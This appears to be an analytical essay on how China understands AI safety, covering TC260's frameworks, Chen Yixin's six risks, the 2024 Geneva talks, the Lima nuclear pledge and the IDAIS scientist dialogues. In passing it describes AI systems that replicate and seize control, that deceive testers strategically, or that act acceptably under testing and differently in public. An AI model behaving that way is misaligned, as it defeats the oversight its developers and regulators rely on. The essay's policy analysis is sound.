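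The plenum decision carries great political authority inside the Party, but it imposed no duties on companies. TC260 began to fill in the details that September with its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*. The framework's principles put innovation first and include a promise to protect national sovereignty. The committee also already warned, briefly, that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, replicate and try to take control from humans, and that it could help people without expertise to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Sheehan describes this version as very light on what Westerners call AI safety, which is fair for the document as a whole.

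In the second version, published in September 2025, TC260 added a fifth principle to the original four, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, the committee also warned that open-source models, which dominate Chinese AI, make it easier for misuse to spread. Sheehan noticed that misuse, loss of control and job losses had all become more prominent. When he asked people involved in the process what this reflected, they told him that safety was on the agenda but "we don't know what we think about it". Threats to "ideological safety" remained on the list of risks.

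TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) records. The drafters write in the preface that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, with models that learn, optimise and recursively improve on their own. They ask whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control, and call for vigilance. Many Western researchers fear recursive self-improvement most, because each system could build a better one faster than people could check it. Nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages cover managing the risks of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

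It would be hard to read that preface as a coded reference to censorship. It refers to technology that improves itself faster than humans can follow, which is a different problem from the one a chatbot that criticises Xi poses for the Party.

The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a scheme in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. It also quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the CAC's technical centres, as saying that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, for back doors in open-source components and for the strength of a model's guardrails.

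Chinese law itself deals less with loss of control. *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (Zou 2026) quotes the article on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law, which has been in force since January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and *anquan* supervision, but it doesn't require developers to test for anything. The revision also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for network operators that neglect their cybersecurity duties with especially serious results. Zou, who teaches law in Beijing, illustrates the need for such laws with criminals who fake faces and voices to defraud people over the phone. A good deal of Chinese AI regulation similarly concerns neither political security nor catastrophic risk.

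Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 by saying that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep it there. In the same speech he objected to American technology restrictions by opposing the stretching of the concept of national security in AI. This objection sounds odd because his own doctrine divides national security into so many branches.

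The English versions of these texts are a poor guide to what the drafters meant. TC260 translates 确保安全 as "ensure safety" in its framework, while an English version of an article in People's Daily (2026) translates the same two words, from Xi's speech, as "ensuring that AI is secure".

In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it doesn't call for slowing down.

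### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released its third framework, the minister of state security published an essay on the same subject. Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and he wrote in a magazine that the CAC publishes. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, sets out his six categories of risk in the original order:

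1. Political security: hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-generated text and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk.
2. Cyberattacks: AI now finds software flaws and links them into attacks automatically. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as marking the change.
3. Espionage and leaks: foreign intelligence agencies gather data with AI, and Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
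4. Unequal development: some countries use export controls, blacklists and closed technology to hold others back.
5. Social governance: opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility create uncertainty, and the law lags behind.
6. War: AI has moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, as Chen thinks the conflict of the United States and Israel with Iran showed.

None of the categories covers loss of control. The passages that JRJ reproduces contain nothing about systems that deceive their developers or improve themselves, or about terrorists who use a model to design a pathogen. The fifth category comes closest, but Chen's concern there is who is legally responsible when a system makes a decision automatically.

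Chen's fourth category matters for the exploitation claim. If China counts American chip controls as an AI security risk, a Chinese delegation that raises them in talks about AI risk would not see itself as changing the subject. Western negotiators who expect to discuss bioweapons may find chips on the agenda from the start.

Political security comes first partly because Xi's doctrine puts it there, and Chen had earlier explained that doctrine at length for Qiushi in *全面贯彻总体国家安全观*. The order also reflects Chen's job, and a health minister would probably have put something else first. Chen's ministry carries out counter-espionage and related "political security" tasks, which the China Leadership Monitor, an American journal on Chinese politics, describes as prominent features of Xi's rule.

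The first category opens with figures on AI use in China, which had more than 500 million users by June 2026 and a daily volume above 140 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Chen argues that with so many people using AI, anyone who wants to spread a rumour has cheap tools and a large audience. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), he warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. Western governments also worry about deepfakes of politicians, and the Bletchley Declaration covers disinformation, but they don't usually describe the threat as one to the political system and its ideology, as Chen does.

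Chen wants to expand state capacity rather than cut back on AI. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, tougher security reviews, closer coordination between departments, specific laws on AI development and use, and more research on chips and basic software. Lee adds that Chen would also strengthen Party leadership and tighten control of data and online information. In the opening, which Cowhig (2026) translates, Chen calls innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement.

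Some of these measures could help with catastrophic risk, whatever Chen's reasons for them. A platform that monitors for coordinated bot accounts might also detect an AI agent attacking a power company. But domestic chips would not make a Chinese model safer, and they would make it harder for Washington to use export controls as leverage.

### Whose control?

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank concerned with technological rivalry with China, thinks Chen's essay is the clearest evidence that China and the United States are having different arguments. She says Americans argue about how fast AI should advance compared with people's ability to test and secure it, while the tension in China is between speed and control. The Party wants AI to spread through the economy as fast as possible without weakening Party control of information, data and social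 order.

Lee concedes that loss-of-control risks are "not absent from Chinese policy", but she asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control over AI.

The phrase is ambiguous. Xi could mean that people in general should be able to stop an AI system, or that the people in charge of China should. Replacing "humans" with "the Party" in Chinese texts helps show how much this matters. In Framework 3.0, the worry becomes that AI will improve itself beyond what the Party can foresee and control. The danger is still the same, because an AI that had escaped the Party in this way would be unlikely to obey anybody else. The substitution does change the meaning when the question is who may use a working AI system, and on whom. A surveillance system that obeys the police perfectly is under the Party's control, and so literally under human control, but the people it watches have no control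 over it.

Sheehan explains the order of China's concerns differently, with a sequence he calls "control, harness, govern". The state first controls a technology's effects on speech and politics. Once it feels secure, it promotes the technology's use in the economy, then deals with the wider social effects. He sees this pattern in China's treatment of the internet. Between roughly 2012 and 2014, the authorities cracked down on influential bloggers and made people legally liable for an offending post if others reposted it 500 times. They then launched the "Internet Plus" campaign to spread online services, and later introduced laws on cybersecurity, personal data and monopolies.

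Sheehan dates the control stage for AI to 2021–2023, when regulators dealt in turn with recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The "AI+" campaign is the harnessing stage. He thinks the governing stage has only just begun, with rules on humanlike chatbots that regulators finalised in April 2026 because of worries about addiction and children.

If Sheehan is right, the 2023 Measures show what the state deals with first, and hawks who quote them are treating the first stage as the whole policy. The Measures would then be a poor guide to what Chinese officials mean by AI safety in 2026. But Sheehan's sequence doesn't show that loss of control comes next, since the rules of the third stage have so far been about social harms. Chen's essay also fits the sequence badly. Three years after the Measures, with AI+ well under way, the minister still puts political security first, so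 political control seems to be a continuing priority rather than a stage China has passed through.

### What leaders say and which agencies act

The case that Chinese leaders take frontier risk seriously rests largely on their speeches. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects several of them. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence and so has an interest in finding willing partners. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. At Davos in 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries could bring on a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everybody ignores.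 Singer adds that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi have both called for measures to prevent loss of human control.

Zhang's and Ding's statements are weaker evidence than the plenum decision and its study guide. They were speaking to foreigners, and a country that is behind in a race has an ordinary interest in telling everyone that racing is reckless. Party leaders wrote the decision and the guide to instruct their own officials. MIRI quotes The Economist's view that the decision was Xi's clearest signal yet that he takes such concerns seriously. But that signal was about monitoring, and neither text contains a call to slow down.

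Lee puts more weight on institutions. She says Chen's ministry and the CAC favor control. The ministry hunts spies and protects the political system, while the CAC runs the content rules and algorithm registration. She sees the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology as favoring speed. They are carrying out AI+, which aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

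The people who work on frontier risk have nothing like the CAC's power over whether a chatbot reaches the public. Lee names the science ministry, which helped issue trial rules on ethics review, along with Shanghai AI Laboratory and some academics. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as a coalition of existing institutions with limited resources. Companies set their priorities accordingly. Lee writes that a Chinese developer usually worries less about some future capability threshold than about politically sensitive output that could ruin the business.

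Lee says her two camps overlap in practice, and the CAC's work also covers both censorship and frontier risk. The CAC, China's chief internet censor, supervised all the work on Framework 3.0, including its warning about recursive self-improvement. Hawks may take this as proof that censorship and safety are the same thing in China. It could also mean that work on frontier risk now has the backing of a powerful agency, which it would not have had if the warning had come from the science ministry. Standards are the most likely way for such warnings to become obligations, since TC260-003 became a requirement in practice without being a law. Early in 2026 China set up a working group on technical standards for AI safety, headed by Zhou Bowen, who also directs Shanghai AI Laboratory. If that group wrote a test for deception or dangerous biological capabilities, and the CAC then made companies pass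 it, the hawks' claim about what China means by AI safety would be very hard to defend.

### Does a controlling party fear uncontrolled AI?

Supporters of talks can accept nearly everything the hawks say about the Party and still argue that it has its own reason to worry about AI. A government so anxious about chatbots that insult its leaders should be even more afraid of an AI system that obeys no one, including those leaders. If so, concern for regime security and fear of losing control would both lead China to want to prevent such a system, and it doesn't matter much which one motivates a Chinese negotiator.

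The reply is strongest at the technical level. The content test samples a model's answers, so it is reliable only if the model behaves the same way afterwards. A model that could detect testing might give assessors 1,000 acceptable answers and then give the public unacceptable ones. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 large language models for seven kinds of frontier risk. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, it found warning signs that several would engage in strategic deception. So even an official who cared only about censorship would have a reason to support research on deceptive AI, and Western labs do much the same research for other purposes.

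It also fits what some American officials have seen of the Party. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he couldn't think of a regime more inclined to plan for catastrophic scenarios than the Party under Xi. He expects the Party to extend its regulation of AI beyond censorship, as it did with internet companies once it realised they posed wider risks.

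But Chinese officials can have reason to fear AI without fearing it. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, suggests that China could respond to a rogue AI simply by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise found that policymakers there mostly regard AI as powerful but governable. The argument depends on a habit of control making officials nervous, but that habit can make them confident instead. Their confidence may be misplaced, since a blackout in China wouldn't stop a system that had copied itself to servers abroad.

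Xi may share some of this confidence. In November 2025 he addressed the Politburo on how to control online discourse, and CSET translated the official summary, Xinhua's *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance*. According to a note with the translation, he seemed to view AI more as a help to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it. He said more about danger in a speech in Shanghai eight months later, but to a different audience.

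The argument is less certain for misuse than for loss of control. Sheehan has suggested, in what he called a "half-baked take", that Chinese officials worry less than Americans about terrorists with AI-designed weapons because they fear the United States and don't think of China as a target of foreign terrorists. Gewirtz called this a bad take and attributed the lack of concern to assumptions about what AI can do, which may be changing. If Gewirtz is right, evidence that models can help to build weapons should persuade Chinese officials, and presenting it is a good use of a meeting. If Sheehan is right, that evidence may not be enough.

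Fear of the United States also discourages caution. Chen cites two American models as the sign of a new era in cyberattacks, and his proposed response includes faster research on Chinese chips and software. A party in that position may see losing control to a rival as more imminent and more likely than losing control to a machine, so it could fully accept the preface to Framework 3.0 and still decide to develop AI quickly.

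The Party's methods can also make the danger worse, because a Chinese engineer who notices that a model has started to deceive its testers may have nobody they can safely tell. According to Lee, DeepSeek reportedly tests its own models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quiet of that debate to "control, not consent".

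## The Geneva talks and the nuclear pledge, 2024

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The two sides described the agreement differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the talks were meant to deal with the dangers of advanced AI and to "improve AI safety". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "government talks on AI" among several areas for dialogue and cooperation and does not mention AI's risks or safety. Xi named AI and climate change as fields where the two countries had common interests. He also told Biden that export controls and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests".

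Julian Gewirtz, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that Beijing gave the Americans "the cold shoulder" when they first proposed putting AI on the agenda. Chinese officials didn't want to discuss AI amid a growing rivalry over it, and they were unhappy about export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also raised the subject with Wang Yi, the foreign minister. Gewirtz doesn't know whether the Americans "wore them down or won them over", but he thinks Beijing agreed once it saw that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose by talking.

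McGuire, who worked on the same council, writes that the Chinese government "has long sought such a dialogue". He and Gewirtz may have different years in mind. The difference matters for the exploitation claim, because if Beijing saw AI talks as a way to get chips, it shouldn't have needed persuading to attend. Gewirtz's account supports the hawks' legitimacy objection more than McGuire's does, since it suggests that Beijing was attracted partly by the chance to look like a leader.

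### Republican reactions to Woodside

Several leading Republicans attacked the Woodside meeting without mentioning AI. The day before it, Jim Risch of Idaho, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and 21 colleagues issued a statement (Office of Senator Jim Risch, *Risch, Colleagues*, 2023). They complained about intellectual property theft and said they were astounded that Biden would meet Xi without the release of detained Americans or any Chinese commitments on fentanyl.

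Risch also accused Biden of "caving to Xi" in exchange for "a series of meaningless working groups and engagement mechanisms", according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Risch on Biden-Xi Meeting*. The statement is undated, and Biden met Xi more than once, but it probably refers to the Woodside summit, because Risch made a similar complaint about that summit soon afterwards, at the confirmation hearing of Kurt Campbell, Biden's nominee for deputy secretary of state. The South China Morning Post's *Senator peppers US State Department nominee Kurt Campbell with questions about China* reports that Risch said Beijing wanted "to tie us up in these mechanisms and use them to constrain our policies".

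In this version of the exploitation claim, China gains American restraint rather than American technology. As evidence, Risch said that China had carried out "aggressive acts at sea and in air" only days after agreeing to resume military talks. He made the same argument about nuclear talks in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Risch on U.S.-China Arms Control Meeting*, also undated. He warned that Beijing could use engagement "as cover to build advantage", and he asked for concrete results and more senior Chinese officials.

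Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the Woodside meeting "fruitless". He was more specific than Risch about what the administration had conceded. In the committee's *McCaul on President Biden's Disappointing Meeting with Chairman Xi* (2023), he objected that it had taken an organisation known for human rights abuses off the Entity List, the American register of foreign bodies that need a licence to receive certain US goods and technology. He didn't connect this concession with AI.

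Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri called Biden's policy "empty engagement". The background notes to his office's *Senator Schmitt Statement on Joe Biden's Meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) include a precedent for judging China's compliance. Xi had assured President Barack Obama that he wouldn't militarise the South China Sea. In February 2016, Xi told his commanders that China must strengthen its presence there, according to a New York Times report quoted in the notes.

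### Four precedents, and a closer one

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic wrote about AI in a Force Distance Times essay in March 2024, seven weeks before American and Chinese officials met in Geneva. They accept that countries often need to cooperate on public goods, and they cite the treaty banning landmines as a success, but they object that China acts in bad faith. They expect Beijing to trade safety promises for technology. They also expect it to sign agreements that hold American AI back, break them, and then demand "greater concessions for future compliance".

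They base this forecast on four precedents of uneven value. The alleged theft of Westinghouse's reactor designs is a precedent for exploitation, but the company had worked with China for years, so there was far more to steal than in a day of talks between officials. The case would be more relevant if the two governments started comparing methods of testing AI models. Sheehan, who favours such exchanges at a fairly general level, told ChinaTalk that learning how to test a model for a capability may indirectly help someone build that capability.

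The North Korean case concerns whether China complies with rules it has agreed to. China insists that it observes the UN sanctions it voted for, but de la Bruyère and Picarsic say it kept helping sanctioned petroleum products into North Korea after the G7, the EU and three other countries asked it to stop. If they are right, China will sometimes vote for a security rule and then neglect it. That is a fair warning about an agreement that would mainly benefit other countries, but a weaker one about an agreement to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, which would also protect China.

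De la Bruyère and Picarsic cite Covid-19 as a precedent. They write that the virus "likely emerged" from a Chinese laboratory that had received American money. That claim is disputed, and American intelligence agencies were divided on the virus's origin when the essay appeared. They also say Beijing withheld critical information in the earliest stages of the outbreak, a point that holds wherever the virus came from. Officials who learned that a Chinese lab had lost control of an AI system would have similar reasons to keep quiet. American experience with crisis lines isn't encouraging either. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line meant for such emergencies, and the Chinese military didn't connect the call. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who nevertheless supports talks, describes the incident in *How Trump and Xi Can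 Do AI Safety*.

De la Bruyère and Picarsic contrast China's "endless" pledges at UN climate conferences with its record number of new coal plants. They don't name a pledge that the plants broke. China's best-known promise was that its carbon emissions would peak before 2030, so building coal plants in 2023 was a bad sign but didn't break that promise. The comparison is still useful because it suggests that a government can accept that a danger is real and keep building what causes it. Either China or the United States could treat advanced AI the same way.

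The essay leaves out an agreement that is closer to AI than any of these. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of commercial secrets by hacking. Kimmel calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable". It covered only theft meant to give companies a competitive advantage, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. An agreement not to develop a model for some forbidden purpose would have the same weakness.

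### The session of 14 May

Before the Geneva talks, American officials wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced AI and expected no particular results, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research and said their technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) reports that one official compared the talks to Cold War efforts with the Soviet Union to prevent a nuclear war, but wouldn't say whether the United States and China might promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

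An official also said in these briefings, "We're focused on how both sides define risk and safety here," according to a preview by the Washington Post. The Biden administration had evidently noticed that the two governments might mean different things by safety, and it treated this as a reason to meet.

Tarun Chhabra, who oversaw technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the delegation also included officials from the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the talks for China. The White House listed six bodies on the Chinese side: the foreign, science and industry ministries,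 the state economic planning agency, the internet regulator (the CAC) and the Party's foreign affairs office.

The Chinese foreign ministry's own list, in a translation by Geopolitechs, is the same.

The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, according to *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024), so each government published its own account. The Americans said they had raised "concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that they didn't elaborate, and mentions China's AI-assisted surveillance of its citizens as background. The complaint may have been mainly about military uses of AI. Before the meeting, an official told reporters that China was deploying AI across its civilian, military and national security sectors in ways that undermined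 American and allied security (South China Morning Post, 2024).

The Chinese side took "a stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" over AI, in Geopolitechs' translation. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), in the state newspaper Global Times, has "suppression" instead of "pressure". The ministry didn't mention chips, but *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singapore research school RSIS, interprets the sentence as a clear reference to export controls. China also wanted the United Nations to lead global AI governance, which Keaten and Chan say could sideline the United States.

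Each delegation therefore spent part of the session on the other's conduct, which had little to do with losing control of AI or with terrorists making pathogens. One Chinese scholar interviewed by Global Times accused Washington of weaponising AI to keep its advantage. Risch had similarly accused Beijing of weaponising working groups.

### Diplomats or regulators?

McGuire recalls a less evenly matched meeting, writing that the United States sent leading technical experts, who outlined the greatest shared risks, while China sent "diplomats who complained about U.S. export controls on AI chips". Singer (2026) gives much the same account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, saying that the "foreign policy experts" on the Chinese side wanted the controls lifted. Brookings also describes a mismatch, and says that political and trade concerns took over the discussion.

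The official lists don't fit this description well. Four of the six Chinese bodies dealt with science, industry, economic planning or the internet. The science ministry had sent its vice minister to Bletchley, and the CAC had led the writing of China's rules for generative AI. The talks therefore included the right agencies to explain to the Americans how China regulates AI.

The delegation lists name the agencies that took part but, apart from the leaders, not the people they sent. A ministry can send someone from its international office who knows little about AI models, and junior officials may let a diplomat do the talking. McGuire's White House job put him in a good position to hear who spoke and about what. The public record shows that a diplomat led the Chinese delegation, but not that only diplomats came.

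The public record also contains little about the American delegation's expertise. Chhabra and Center both held policy jobs, and the White House named only the others' departments. One of these was the Commerce Department, which housed the new US AI Safety Institute but also administered the export controls. Chinese officials could therefore take complaints about chips directly to the department responsible.

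### What Geneva says about the hawks' claims

China did bring up American restrictions at the Geneva meeting on AI risk, as the hawks would have predicted. McGuire thinks this put "on full display" Beijing's view of safety talks as a way to catch up in AI. That reading is plausible, but the complaint is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese officials make it almost everywhere. Sullivan said in November 2024 that Xi himself, and China "at all levels", had not been shy about objecting to the controls. Beijing also had a more suitable place to complain, a commercial working group set up by the Biden administration that covered export controls. McCaul condemned that group as "at best naive, but also dangerous", in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul on Admin Decision to Start Working Group with China*.

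As far as outsiders can tell, China gained nothing from the talks. Singer writes that a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, was rejected in 2024. He doesn't say who proposed it or what China would have promised. The talks didn't visibly hold Washington back either, though Risch had feared they would. A week after Geneva, RSIS cited a report that the Americans might extend their controls from chips to AI software. De la Bruyère and Picarsic were right to expect China to seek easier access to American technology, but the exchange they predicted required Washington to agree to sell it.

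The session reveals much less about what Chinese officials mean by safety. A government might want advanced chips for its economy, its army, its censors or its safety researchers, and asking for them doesn't show which. In their account, the Chinese said that AI should be "beneficial, safe, and fair" and didn't mention ideology or political stability. If the two delegations compared definitions of risk and safety, as the Americans had hoped, neither government published the results. The CAC's attendance doesn't settle the matter, because the agency is both China's censor and its main AI regulator and would have attended in either role.

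McGuire and Singer agree about most of what happened but give different advice. McGuire recommends "maximum pressure" on chips alongside any dialogue. Singer also opposes easing the chip controls, but he blames the failure largely on mismatched expectations, which better preparation could fix. The awkward one-day meeting in Geneva is consistent with either view. Singer suggests that the two sides start with how to test models for extreme risks, without showing each other the prompts they use to make a model reveal sensitive data.

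### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The sentence about nuclear weapons comes in the middle of a paragraph about AI, though it doesn't mention AI itself, and Sullivan presented it to reporters as a step forward on AI safety.

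The United States committed to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official urged China to do the same. That same month, RSIS proposed the subject for the next round of talks, partly because China's arsenal was growing fast. It cited an estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads in January 2024, up from 350 in 2021, compared with 3,708 American warheads.

China seems to have changed its position during the year. At the briefing in Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that Beijing had recently refused to endorse a text from a Seoul conference ruling out the use of AI in nuclear launches. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan replied without explaining the change: "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

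Sullivan made a modest case for the statement, saying that the two countries had never made it together before and that "you need to start somewhere". He worried about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on virtually anything in either field. He didn't think anybody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to a machine.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, value the statement for a different reason. They say that each country had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge, whatever the other did, and that the governments negotiated only when and how to say so, without making a formal agreement. They think later understandings about AI could take the same form.

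This answers the compliance claim well, because a country that would keep humans in control anyway loses little if the other side cheats. But if both governments had already decided to keep humans in control, the Lima statement only reassured each about the other and didn't change what either would do.

American officials who have negotiated with China still think nuclear risk is one of the more promising subjects. Kimmel asked seven former officials to rate twelve possible topics for an AI safety dialogue. They thought progress was more likely than not on only two, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. Six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety work were more hopeful about almost every topic. Both samples are tiny and drawn mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, but the officials' pessimism comes from experience negotiating with China.

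McGuire calls the Lima statement "sensible and important" but argues that it can't be repeated. He thinks nuclear launch is "likely a class of one" among military uses of AI, because the United States and China would not willingly give up AI's advantages in any other capability. He expects China to regard a limit on its AI as a form of arms control, which it has long distrusted. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions to the Americans contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China also never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. By McGuire's account, American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance before that crisis, but within nine months of it the two governments had signed agreements on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban.

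Kimmel argues that China now appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while its arsenal is smaller, and sees this as the stronger parallel to AI.

McGuire's argument is convincing about weapons but less so about misuse by terrorists, which the two countries could work to prevent without either army giving anything up. A promise to test models before release for their ability to help people make pathogens would be harder to get than the Lima statement, because the tests would take Chinese companies time and money. It would still be much easier to get than a limit on military AI, and it would serve an interest that McGuire accepts the two countries share.

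The nuclear sentence gives the hawks less to object to than any other text from Woodside, Geneva or Lima. Its idea of human control matches what Western scientists mean by safety. Channing Lee's question about whose control Xi has in mind hardly matters here, since each leader presumably wants to keep the decision in human hands at the top of his own government. China also agreed to the sentence without any relief from export controls, which Xi complained about in Lima and Biden defended. Its agreement counts against the prediction that Beijing would trade safety promises for technology, though China may have agreed only because this promise required so little of it.

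China may not keep its word. Foreigners can't inspect the software in Chinese or American command bunkers, and Schmitt's example of the South China Sea is a reason not to treat Xi's assurance to a president as a guarantee.

Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether he was confident that Donald Trump, who had just won the election, would carry out the agreement. "No, obviously not," he said. RSIS had warned in May that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. The Geneva session was the only one held under Biden, and when Trump's officials took over, they mocked the idea of AI safety. According to Gewirtz, a dialogue had no chance by then because "the United States didn't even want it".

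## Dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

American and Chinese officials met once to talk about AI while Biden was president. Chinese and Western scientists met three times in that period, and have met twice since, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University. According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), they wanted to inform talks between governments and to prevent worst-case outcomes from AI, including human extinction. FAR.AI, a research organisation,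 ran the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project and later became an independent non-profit, has run the others.

| Place | Date | Hosts | Subject of the joint statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development |
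| Venice | September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a "global public good" |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive people |
| London | April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

American foundations have paid at least part of the cost. Good Ventures lists two grants, totaling $1,167,513, to the Safe AI Forum for its work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended both grants. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues themselves. Chinese institutes co-hosted the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, but the grant records don't show what they contributed.

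The Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua is older and covers AI and national security. Its American members include Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in the Obama White House, and David Edelman of MIT, another former official. At a UN conference in Geneva in mid-2026, Edelman described its work alongside a Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), recorded there, he says such dialogues explore ideas that governments can take up or ignore, with "total deniability". Neither Edelman nor Hass says who pays for it. Its influence is harder to trace than that of IDAIS, which publishes what its participants agree on.

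### What the scientists signed

Chinese scientists put their names to two warnings in the days around the Bletchley summit. On 26 October 2023, Yao, several other Chinese academics and Western colleagues published a paper that called for tighter regulation of advanced AI. The statement from Ditchley Park followed within a week and called for coordinated action to prevent "uncontrolled frontier AI development from posing unacceptable risks to humanity". IDAIS lists 19 signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions.

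The scientists were more specific in Beijing the following March. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to reproduce or upgrade itself unless people have expressly agreed and helped
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
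- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability. A country would keep its access to global markets only if an international audit found its rules good enough. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems wouldn't cross the lines, and the signatories asked them to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

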